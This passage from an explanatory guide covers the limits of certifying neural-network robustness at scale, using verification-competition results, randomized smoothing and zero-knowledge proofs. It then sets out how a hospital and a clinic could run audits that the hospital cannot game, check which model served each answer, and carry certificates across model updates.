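4. *Ask where d comes from.* It has to hold throughout the box. The small differences that Liang and colleagues measured on three inputs, or the tolerances that TAO derives from 50, do not guarantee this.
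5. *Check the number format in service.* Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, while numbers in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart. If the hospital switches to 16 bits to save money, it needs a new d.
6. *Consider deploying the integer network.* Whole-number sums come out the same in any order as long as they don't overflow, so differences between processors disappear. The certificate still has to allow for the rounding that the integer network does between its layers.

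## Why certification and proof stop scaling to large networks

The largest network that PANDA has certified has 2.9 million parameters, while language models have billions. An owner who tries to certify a much larger network may run out of time or memory. If the calculation finishes, the bound may be too loose to certify anything. Even a good bound that took half an hour to compute could take days to prove.

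### No known exact method is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Checking a counterexample to a robustness claim takes one run of the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is hard.

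A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Write false as 0 and true as 1. This condition fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, add a second term for each variable x:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

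This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. If the margin is the sum of all these terms, it is zero when every variable is 0 or 1 and every condition holds, and positive otherwise. The network is therefore robust around the point (0.5, 0.5, …) with radius 0.5 exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast exact verifier would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do after more than fifty years of trying.

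NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved them all.

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from checking fewer of the exponentially many cases described in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, and splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the ranges it finds along the way often show that a ReLU is always on or always off. This made it possible to verify properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and up to 2^300 cases, or about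 10^90. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs decided all 186 of the competition's claims about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

### Time and memory

CROWN avoids the cases, but its computation time grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Zhong and colleagues derive this by counting matrix products. Each backward step multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. A bound for layer k needs about k such steps, so the bounds for all m layers need about m²/2 steps. Doubling the depth quadruples the arithmetic, and quadrupling the width multiplies it by 4³ = 64.

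CROWN took 0.44 seconds on PANDA's largest network. A fully connected network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons is eight times as deep and four times as wide, so it would take 8² · 4³ = 4,096 times as long, or about half an hour on one processor core. The hospital could accept that running time, but memory is a more serious obstacle.

Each backward step produces a table with one coefficient for every pair of neurons, one from each of two layers. For two layers of 100,000 neurons, the table has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. CROWN needs one table for the lower bound and another for the upper, or 80 gigabytes in total, but the largest graphics card available in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes of memory.

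Layers of this size are common. The first layer of the image-recognition network VGG16 produces 64 numbers for each of 224 · 224 pixels, or about 3.2 million. A language model that represents each word fragment with 4,096 numbers has 409,600 numbers per layer when its input is 100 fragments long, and a single table between two such layers would take about 670 gigabytes.

A certification program can save memory by calculating a few rows at a time and discarding them. A prover can't do this as easily, because in PANDA the hospital has to commit to all the coefficients. A full-sized number in PANDA's number system also takes about 32 bytes, so a table of 10 billion entries could take up 320 gigabytes.

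### How the bound loosens with depth

CROWN's lines leave a gap around every unstable ReLU, and the gap grows as the neuron's range widens. Gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which enlarges the gaps there.

Suppose two neurons always receive the same input z, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts twice the second neuron's output from twice the first's. The result is always 0. But CROWN bounds each ReLU separately, with an upper line of 0.5·z + 0.05 and a lower line of z. Its upper limit for the difference is therefore

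2·(0.5·z + 0.05) − 2·z = 0.1 − z ≤ 0.2,

and its lower limit is −0.2. The range has doubled. If ten layers in a row follow this pattern, CROWN ends up with a range of −102.4 to 102.4 for a number that is always 0.

Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, but many of their neurons respond to the same features of the input, and CROWN loses these relationships in the same way. The size of the weights also matters. With weights of 0.5 instead of 2, the range in this example would halve at each layer.

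Splitting closes these gaps, but a deep network may have thousands that matter, and closing them all this way brings back the exponential growth that CROWN was meant to avoid.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 claims (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Almost a third of the claims came from SafeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, so the overall share is weak evidence about large networks, and the results for individual benchmarks are more informative.

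| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Claims | Decided by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| MetaRoom (indoor photographs) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
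| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks are the largest in the table, but they have only five inputs, so an input can change in few directions. The radius matters as much as the number of inputs. The MetaRoom networks have thousands of inputs, but the claims concern camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet claims are harder than average because the benchmark organizers removed the claims that plain CROWN could prove.

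The second-placed program, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 claims. Two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, yet it came close to a program that had been developed for years. This suggests that the remaining claims are hard for current methods, and that better programming alone would not settle many of them.

PANDA proves CROWN bounds without splitting, so SuperSimple is a fairer comparison. This deliberately minimal program runs a standard attack and then tries CROWN, with and without optimized slopes. It proved 544 claims, against 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. On SafeNLP, the source of PANDA's text models, SuperSimple proved 161 claims, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662. If PANDA's own test claims resemble these, many of the claims that CROWN left uncertified were false, and a better method would prove only some of the rest.

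Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius alters the classification. A radius of 2/255 is two brightness levels. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. They tested each network on 10,000 images and gave the verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds per image.

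| Images | Radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

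At a radius of 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may only reflect the time limit. If every undecided claim were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's 72.62%. The 2,994 undecided claims took about 35 days of computing time.

Progress at the larger radius has been slow. The best figure in the table for 8/255 is about 3.5 percentage points above what Gowal and colleagues reached with interval training in 2018.

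### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than the networks above because of their attention mechanism, which computes how much each part of the input influences the others. It multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division, and each of these operations needs its own linear bounds.

The competition's vision transformers, which classify CIFAR-10 images, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers replaced one type of normalization with another that is easier to verify. The perturbation radius is 1/255, and the benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could certify or that a strong attack could break. Alpha-beta-CROWN decided more than half of the 200 claims. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

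*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a zonotope-based method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method tried to certify claims that the model's predicted next word fragment stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of the claims. The method relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but tests showed that some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is encouraging, but the tests could have missed a counterexample, so a bound that depends on such a factor isn't certified in the strict sense.

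### Changes of wording

The clinic would learn little about the effect of rewording even from a perfect bound of this kind. Distances between embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent word fragments) poorly measure differences in meaning, and most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "mild" at (0.2, 0.9), "slight" at (0.6, 0.5) and "severe" at (0.3, 0.6). A box around "mild" needs a radius of 0.4 to include "slight". That box also includes "severe", which is only 0.3 away, so a model that is robust at this radius has to treat mild and severe chest pain alike. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the problem can still arise because opposites often appear in similar sentences. A rewording that adds or removes a word also changes the length of the input, so it lies outside the box at any radius.

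Checking each actual wording avoids these problems but takes too many runs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten fragments. A short list of permitted substitutions reduces the number. Five choices for each of ten words give about 9.8 million versions, which a small classifier could process.

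SafeNLP generates typing errors, word substitutions and paraphrases of each sentence, computes an embedding for each version, and draws the smallest box that contains them all. Each claim is that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The box is based on real rewordings, but a paraphrase that was not generated may fall outside it. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refuted claims do not necessarily mean that a patient could trigger a wrong answer.

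### Randomized smoothing

Some researchers give up certainty to reach larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier, NNV, that offers a statistical method for large networks with only a probabilistic guarantee. Randomized smoothing also gives a statistical guarantee, but that guarantee includes a radius.

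The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. The noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class. If p is above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a straight-line distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the standard bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

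The formula comes from the worst case, in which the region where the model gives the top class has a flat boundary and the attacker moves the input straight towards it. Since 99% of the noisy copies fall on the input's side of the boundary, the input is 2.33 standard deviations away from it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the attacker can move the input 2.33 · 0.5 = 1.16 before it reaches the boundary and the top class loses its majority.

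The formula doesn't depend on the size or design of the network, which is the method's main attraction. But when we convert the radius into a box, the box shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by 1.16/√3,072 = 0.021, or about five brightness levels. For the 150,528 values of a VGG16 image, the same radius allows a change of less than one level.

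The owner cannot calculate p exactly for a large network, so has to estimate it. If all n noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. Establishing p ≥ 0.99 takes 688 copies if they all get the same class, and more if some do not. Even 100,000 copies with the same class would raise the radius only to about 1.9.

If the model is hidden, the hospital would have to prove each of these runs. South and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per proof on a small image classifier, and at that rate 688 proofs would take about 36 minutes. zkLLM needed 388 seconds per proof for Llama-2-7B, so 688 proofs would take three days and 100,000 would take more than a year. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so the hospital would need many noisy runs for every answer it gives the clinic.

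The clinic also has to know that the noise was random. Suppose the true p is only 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.13. The hospital could draw about 1,150 noisy copies, discard those that the model put in another class, and submit proofs for the remaining 688 or so. Every proof would be valid, and the clinic would accept a radius of 1.16. To prevent this, the hospital should commit to the model and fix the number of copies before the clinic supplies a number. A public rule should then generate the noise from that number, as with tests at random points. The input is public too, so the clinic can compute the noisy copies itself and check that none is missing.

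### One run is much easier to prove than a bound

Proofs of inference already cover models far too large for any certified bound. zkLLM takes 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, not much longer than the 226 seconds PANDA takes for its largest network, although the two ran on different hardware. Llama-2-7B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as that network. Zhong and colleagues cite two newer systems for proving language-model inference, zkGPT and DeepProve.

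Computing CROWN's bounds takes far more multiplications than running the network, because CROWN tracks more numbers. A run of the network carries one number per neuron from layer to layer, so a layer of n neurons takes about n² multiplications. CROWN carries a coefficient for every pair of neurons in two layers, and repeats its backward calculation for each layer. For PANDA's largest network, one run takes about 2.9 million multiplications, while CROWN's matrix products take about 5.4 billion.

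PANDA's proof still has to cover the coefficients, although it doesn't repeat all those multiplications. A run of the network applies ReLU to 3,072 numbers, but CROWN splits about 11 million coefficients by sign across the lower and upper bounds, and PANDA needs lookups for each coefficient. This helps explain why lookups take most of its proving time.

Even one run of a language model is difficult to prove, mainly because of the steps that are not sums and products. *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a system that proves each layer separately, found that handling these steps with lookup tables had no measurable effect on how well three small language models predicted text. Simple polynomial approximations more than doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *NanoZK* puts the loss at only 0.05% to 0.5% for systems, such as zkGPT, that choose the polynomials together with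 the range of each activation.

A proof of inference can also require less computation because it covers less of the model. Liang and colleagues prove only the sums and products in a specially designed transformer. They treat the scaling factors for its normalization and attention steps as public inputs, without proving them correct. Such a proof does not meet the standard of structural completeness, so somebody must check the omitted parts in another way.

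### Faster provers and smaller pieces

Graphics processors could speed up the proofs, since PANDA's tests used a single processor core, but the gain in network size would be modest. In the same time, a prover 100 times as fast could handle a network ten times as wide if the work grows with n², as the number of coefficients does, or 4.6 times as wide if it grows with n³. For the network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, PANDA's time on one core would rise from 226 seconds to between 2.7 and 11 days. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce this to a few hours at most, if there were enough memory.

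Proof composition divides a long proof into parts and links them through shared commitments. Many machines can then work at once, and each needs less memory. The verifier can also check the parts in parallel. *NanoZK* reports that checking a 12-layer model took 41 seconds in sequence and 4 seconds on 12 threads. At GPT-2's width of 768, the projected times are about 6 minutes in sequence and 30 seconds in parallel. A bound calculation also divides into backward steps and, after splitting, into cases. However, composition leaves the total work unchanged and cannot tighten a loose bound.

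### Models that are easier to certify

Training for certifiability tightens the bound, and the certified accuracies above depend on it, but it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy at radii that matter. At a radius of 8/255, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 57%. A hospital should be reluctant to accept less accurate diagnoses in return for a certificate at a tiny radius. In language models, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, limiting how fast the scores can change also prevents attention from focusing sharply on one part of the text, which some tasks require.

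Another option is to certify fewer kinds of change. The cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to the network that evaluates its images, and varies only the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. Because only these five inputs vary, alpha-beta-CROWN could decide 20 of 21 claims on networks with up to 68 million parameters. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on the quality of the generator.

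The hospital's most practical choice is probably to certify a small component. It could use a large, fixed language model to turn patients' reports into embeddings, and a small classifier to turn the embeddings into risk levels. PANDA can prove a bound for a classifier of this size in about 23 seconds. The large model then needs only proofs of inference, which show that a particular report's embedding lies inside the certified box. If a misspelt report lands outside the box, the certificate does not apply, and the clinic can send the report to a doctor.

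## How to run an audit and keep its result valid in deployment

A hospital that needs 23 seconds to certify its risk classifier at one patient report can certify 100 reports in under 40 minutes. How much the results tell a clinic about its own patients depends on who chose the reports, and when. An audit that outsiders can rely on goes in this order:

1. The hospital commits to the model and agrees with the auditor on the radius, the claim, the number of test inputs and the pass mark.
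2. Only then does the auditor draw the test inputs, at random, from a source the hospital doesn't control.
3. The hospital tries to certify every input and reports every attempt, including the failures.
4. The hospital publishes the certificates with their scope: the model version, the population the inputs came from, the radius and the allowance for rounding.
5. In service, the hospital ties its answers to the same commitment.

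### Why the test data must come after the commitment

A sound proof about a known test set can still be a poor guide to how the model will perform on the next patient, because it covers only the inputs named in the statement. Luck and colleagues showed that an owner who sees even part of the test data before committing can build a model that passes the audit and behaves badly on new data from the same source. The commitment doesn't prevent this, since the hospital still serves the model it committed to. An honest hospital can cause a milder version of the same problem by training 20 models and keeping the one that scores best on a public benchmark.

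Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure audit by what a pass establishes about the whole population behind the test data. Take accuracy, and let t be the highest error rate the auditor will accept. The auditor can measure the error only on a sample, so the definition allows some slack, δ:

- *Target*: the error rate across the population is at most t.
- *Test*: the error rate on the sample is at most t + δ.
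- *Guarantee*: the error rate across the population is at most t + 2δ.

A secure audit must meet four conditions. A model that meets the target passes, except with a small probability. The owner cannot change the model after committing to it. The auditor learns nothing about the model except that it meets the target. A model that misses the guarantee fails, except with a small probability, however the owner produced it.

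Earlier definitions lacked the last condition. Formally, it requires an efficient procedure that can recover, from any prover able to pass the audit, a model that fits the commitment and meets the guarantee. The procedure must succeed almost as often as the prover passes.

Luck and colleagues propose a template that follows the order above. The owner commits to the model, the auditor draws n independent samples from the population and sends them to the owner, and the owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those samples. Standard commitment schemes and proof systems are sufficient.

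The security argument depends on the order of these steps. The owner must commit to a model before the auditor draws the sample, so a bad model passes only if it happens to do better on the sample than it does overall. A cheating owner might try to open the commitment to a different model for each sample. The security proof rules this out with a hypothetical second run of the same prover on a fresh sample. If the two runs yield different models, the owner has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible.

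For accuracy, the probability that the sample misleads the auditor by more than δ is at most

2·e^(−2nδ²),

which is about 0.07% for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02. With t = 5%, the pass mark is an observed error rate of 7%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less almost always passes, and a model above 9% almost always fails. Between 5% and 9%, the audit can go either way. Halving δ takes four times as many samples.

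### Who supplies the inputs

An audit usually reveals the test data to the model's owner, so nobody can safely reuse that data in the next audit. Luck and colleagues list three solutions: collect fresh data regularly, hide the data from the owner with secure multi-party computation, or audit continuously on users' own queries. PANDA can't hide the data because it makes every tested input public. FairProof needs no test set because it issues a certificate for each customer during deployment, but Luck and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee before deployment.

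The inputs also have to come from the population the clinic will use the model on. A sample of adults supports no conclusion about children, and a sample from last summer may not represent patients during a winter with a new virus.

The clinic is the natural source of fresh reports, but the hospital may suspect it of picking awkward cases. They can resolve this with commitments of their own. The clinic commits to a numbered list of reports. Each side then commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which reports go into the audit. Neither side can control the sum, but the side that reveals last could work out the selection first and refuse to reveal its number if the selection is unfavourable. The rules should therefore count a refusal by the hospital as a failed audit.

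Deposits can also discourage a walkout. In the 2022 paper *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the owner commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set, and an owner who cannot or will not prove the promised accuracy loses the deposit. Luck and colleagues find that this scheme puts the steps in the right order, though the 2022 paper does not work out what a pass implies for new data.

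### What 100 certificates support

Luck and colleagues work through accuracy and one measure of fairness. The same reasoning applies to robustness, because each input either gets a certificate or doesn't. Let s be the *certifiable share*, the fraction of the population for which the hospital can produce a certificate at the agreed radius. If the auditor draws 100 inputs independently, the chance that all of them pass is s^100. This chance is 5% when

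s = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.970.

If the certifiable share were below 97%, an audit would get 100 certificates out of 100 less than 5% of the time, so that result supports a share of at least 97% at 95% confidence. The general formula for accuracy would support a share of only about 86%, because it has to work for any observed error rate.

When some inputs fail, the supported share is the value of s at which that many failures or fewer would happen 5% of the time. For one failure, this means solving

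s^100 + 100·(1 − s)·s^99 = 0.05.

| Certified out of 100 | Share supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 99 | 95.3% |
| 98 | 93.8% |
| 95 | 89.8% |
| 90 | 83.6% |

An auditor needs 299 inputs without a failure to support a share of 99%, which takes just under two hours of proving at 23 seconds per input. A share of 99.9% requires 2,995 inputs and about 19 hours.

The calculation assumes independent draws. Ten reports from each of ten patients are weaker evidence than one report from each of 100 patients, since a patient's reports resemble each other. The network can also be less robust for one group of patients than the overall figure indicates. If only 10 of the 100 reports mention chest pain and all 10 pass, they support a share of just 74% for chest-pain patients. A clinic that cares about this group should ask for a separate sample of their reports.

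The auditor should count an input as a success only if the certified class is also correct, which requires a doctor's verdict on each report. Otherwise, a network that calls every patient low risk would score 100 out of 100.

None of these figures apply if the hospital chooses the inputs. A hospital that can certify only half of its reports could find 100 that pass by checking about 200, and the published bundle would look the same as one from an audit in which every report passed. If the clinic has 10,000 reports and the hospital picks 100 of them, the certificates prove only that at least 1% of the 10,000 are certifiable.

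Repeating the audit and hiding the failures has a similar effect. With a true share of 95%, a perfect score has a 0.6% chance of occurring in one audit but an 11% chance of occurring at least once in 20. The clinic can correct for this only if it knows how many audits were run. For 20 audits, it divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20, and a perfect score then supports a share of 94% instead of 97%.

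PANDA's test results don't support a figure of this kind because Zhong and colleagues took their inputs from benchmarks. They certified 54 of 100 medical queries, which would support a share of about 45% if the queries had been a random sample of a clinic's reports.

### Checking which model answered

Even a perfect audit offers little assurance if the hospital then answers queries with a cheaper model. The most direct safeguard is a proof of inference for each answer, checked against the same commitment as the robustness certificates. Each proof takes seconds for a small classifier, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports around 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

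The hospital can postpone the proofs instead. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system in which the auditor receives commitments to the clients' queries and the answers they got. In a later audit, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the answers came from the certified model. The auditor sees no sensitive data, and the clients don't have to take part. OATH checks fairness, but similar commitments would let an auditor check that answers came from a model with robustness certificates. Luck and colleagues note that OATH assumes the owner, the clients and the auditor do not collude.

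With such records, the auditor can check a random selection of answers. If 1% of the answers differ from the committed model's, 299 random checks find at least one of them with 95% probability, by the same formula as for random paths. If 10% differ, 29 checks are enough. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of queries, so the added computing time per query falls as queries increase. zkLLM takes 388 seconds for one proof on Llama-2-7B, so 299 proofs take 32 hours, or about 1.2 seconds per query over 100,000 queries.

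Spot checks work only if the hospital cannot predict which answers the auditor will check. The hospital should also sign every answer, or it could later deny having given it. A wrong answer may have harmed a patient before anyone checks it, so the clinic might still demand an immediate proof for its most serious decisions. If the hospital uses a cheaper model that happens to give the same answer as the committed one, it can still prove the answer correct and pass the check, but the patient loses nothing because the answer is the same.

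If two companies run copies of the model and at least one is honest, a client can ask both and investigate only when their answers differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that then identifies the correct answer in a number of rounds logarithmic in the model's size. For this, the hospital would have to trust a second company with its weights.

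Secure hardware offers a lower-cost way to verify that every answer comes from the audited model. The clinic compares the hash of the weights in the hardware's signed statement with the one in the audit. The statement should also include a random number from the clinic, so that the hospital cannot replay an old statement, and the key that protects the clinic's connection, so that the answers have to come from inside the sealed region. If the certificates use a polynomial commitment, the program in the sealed region has to recompute that commitment from the weights. In benchmark runs by Schnabl and colleagues, using the sealed region cost more than twice as much as using the same processor cores without it.

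### Certificates after an update

Changing one weight changes the commitment, so the old certificates no longer apply directly. For a small classifier, the simplest remedy is to repeat the audit. The hospital needs new inputs because it has already seen the old ones.

It may also be able to carry an old certificate over by proving that the update was small. At radius 0.4, CROWN shows that the example network's margin is at least 0.05. Suppose an update cuts the weight on ReLU(z1) from 1 to 0.98. The new margin is

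0.98·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) = g − 0.02·ReLU(z1).

ReLU(z1) is at most 2.3 in this box, so the margin falls by at most 0.046 and stays at 0.004 or more. If the update cuts the weight to 0.97, the margin could fall by 0.069, which is more than the 0.05 available, so the old certificate no longer proves robustness. The updated network is still robust, and a new run of CROWN gives a bound of 0.029, but the hospital needs a new proof to show this.

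Even in the first case, the clinic can rely on the old certificate only if it was for a margin of at least 0.046, since a certificate for a margin of at least 0 leaves no allowance for any change. The hospital also has to prove that the weight changed by no more than 0.02 and that ReLU(z1) never exceeds 2.3.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, present zero-knowledge proofs about the difference between two committed models. An owner can prove one of three limits on the change to a table of weights:

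- *Norm*: the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most a limit B.
- *Rank*: the table of changes is a sum of at most r simple tables, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune large models, produces changes of this form.
- *Sparsity*: at most k weights changed.

Among limits on an update's norm, rank and sparsity, only a limit on the norm helps preserve a robustness certificate. The last layer of the example network has the weights (1, −1). A rank-one update that changes them to (−1, 1) swaps the two classes for every patient. Changing only the first weight, from 1 to −1, satisfies the strictest sparsity limit, but then the high-risk score is never below the low-risk score. Limits on rank and sparsity can still be used to show a regulator that an update stayed within an approved procedure.

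The proof of the norm limit B can accept an update whose norm is four times the limit. The proof gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed changes, and checks that the total is below a threshold. The prover repeats this with new signs, 40 times in the tests. With the published formula and an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold is about 4.4·B. If the owner changes a single weight by 4·B, every total is plus or minus 4·B, so the check always passes. Shang and colleagues report that their prototype rejected 498 of 500 updates with a norm of 1.5·B. The threshold from the published formula should catch only about one in eight of those updates, so the prototype may have used a stricter one. An owner could avoid the problem by proving the sum of the squared changes directly, for example with the sum-check protocol that PANDA already uses for matrix products.

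Shang and colleagues also tested all three proofs together on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with LoRA. Proving took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking took 10.5 milliseconds. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the raw differences between the weights. The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a real system's times could be quite different. Shang and colleagues also show that short proofs depend on such limits on the update. If an update may change a fixed fraction of the weights in any way, a proof that is secure even against unlimited computing power has to grow in proportion to the model's size.

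These proofs restrict the weights without establishing how the network behaves, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying a norm limit by a Lipschitz constant gives a bound on the change in the scores, but that bound can be very loose. In the GPT-2 test, each feedforward table had a norm limit of 3.0. The same limit on the example network's last layer would allow the swap from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which has a norm of 2.83. For a network small enough for PANDA, repeating the audit is usually better.

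### What published certificates reveal

A zero-knowledge proof of robustness reveals only the statement it proves, but that statement contains information about the model. Each published certificate shows that the decision boundary, where the model switches between classes, does not pass through a particular box. Anyone who collects many certificates can map regions where the boundary cannot be.

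Apart from the predicted class, a single certificate at an agreed radius reveals at most one bit of information. Publishing the largest radius the hospital could certify reveals much more. At (1, 0.15), CROWN can certify the example network at any radius below 0.15, and the boundary is exactly 0.15 away, at x2 = 0. Anyone who knows this radius knows how far to move the input to change the prediction. The hospital should therefore fix one radius for all inputs in advance and claim only as large a margin as it needs for rounding and updates.

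The duty to report every attempt exposes the failures, which are the most useful results for an attacker because they point to inputs that may be close to the decision boundary. Publishing only the number of failures doesn't help if the drawn inputs are public, since anyone can see which ones lack a certificate. The hospital could instead prove in zero knowledge that at least 97 of the 100 inputs have valid certificates, without showing which. This would take extra proving time, and the clinic would no longer learn which inputs failed.

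Customers who can query the model gain less from the certificates, because they can find the boundary without them. The example network predicts low risk at (1, 0.5) and high risk at (1, −0.1). A customer can locate the boundary between these points to within 0.0006 using ten queries, each halfway between the closest known low-risk and high-risk points. Certificates matter more when the public can read them but only a few customers can query the model.

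### Checklist for a third party

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Commitment | A date before the draw. Coverage of the weights, the operations and the preprocessing. |
| Claim | A radius in units of the original input, and a comparison with every rival class. |
| Rules | A number of inputs, a pass mark and a radius that both sides fixed before the draw. |
| Test inputs | Random, independent draws from the population that will use the model, with no earlier access for the owner. |
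| Count | Certificates and failures that add up to the number of inputs drawn, and a list of all earlier audits, including abandoned ones. |
| Correctness | A correct label for every input, with wrong predictions counted as failures. |
| Proofs | A successful run of the verification software on your own computer, with the same model commitment in every proof. |
| Confidence | Your own calculation of the supported share, with separate figures for the groups you care about. |
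| Rounding | A certified margin larger than the possible difference between the proved and the served model. |
| Served model | Signed answers, plus proofs of inference, random spot checks or a fresh hardware statement that matches the commitment. |
| Updates | A new commitment for every version, with either a new audit or a proof that the old margin covers the change. |
| Expiry | A date or an event, such as a new patient group, after which the owner has to repeat the audit. |
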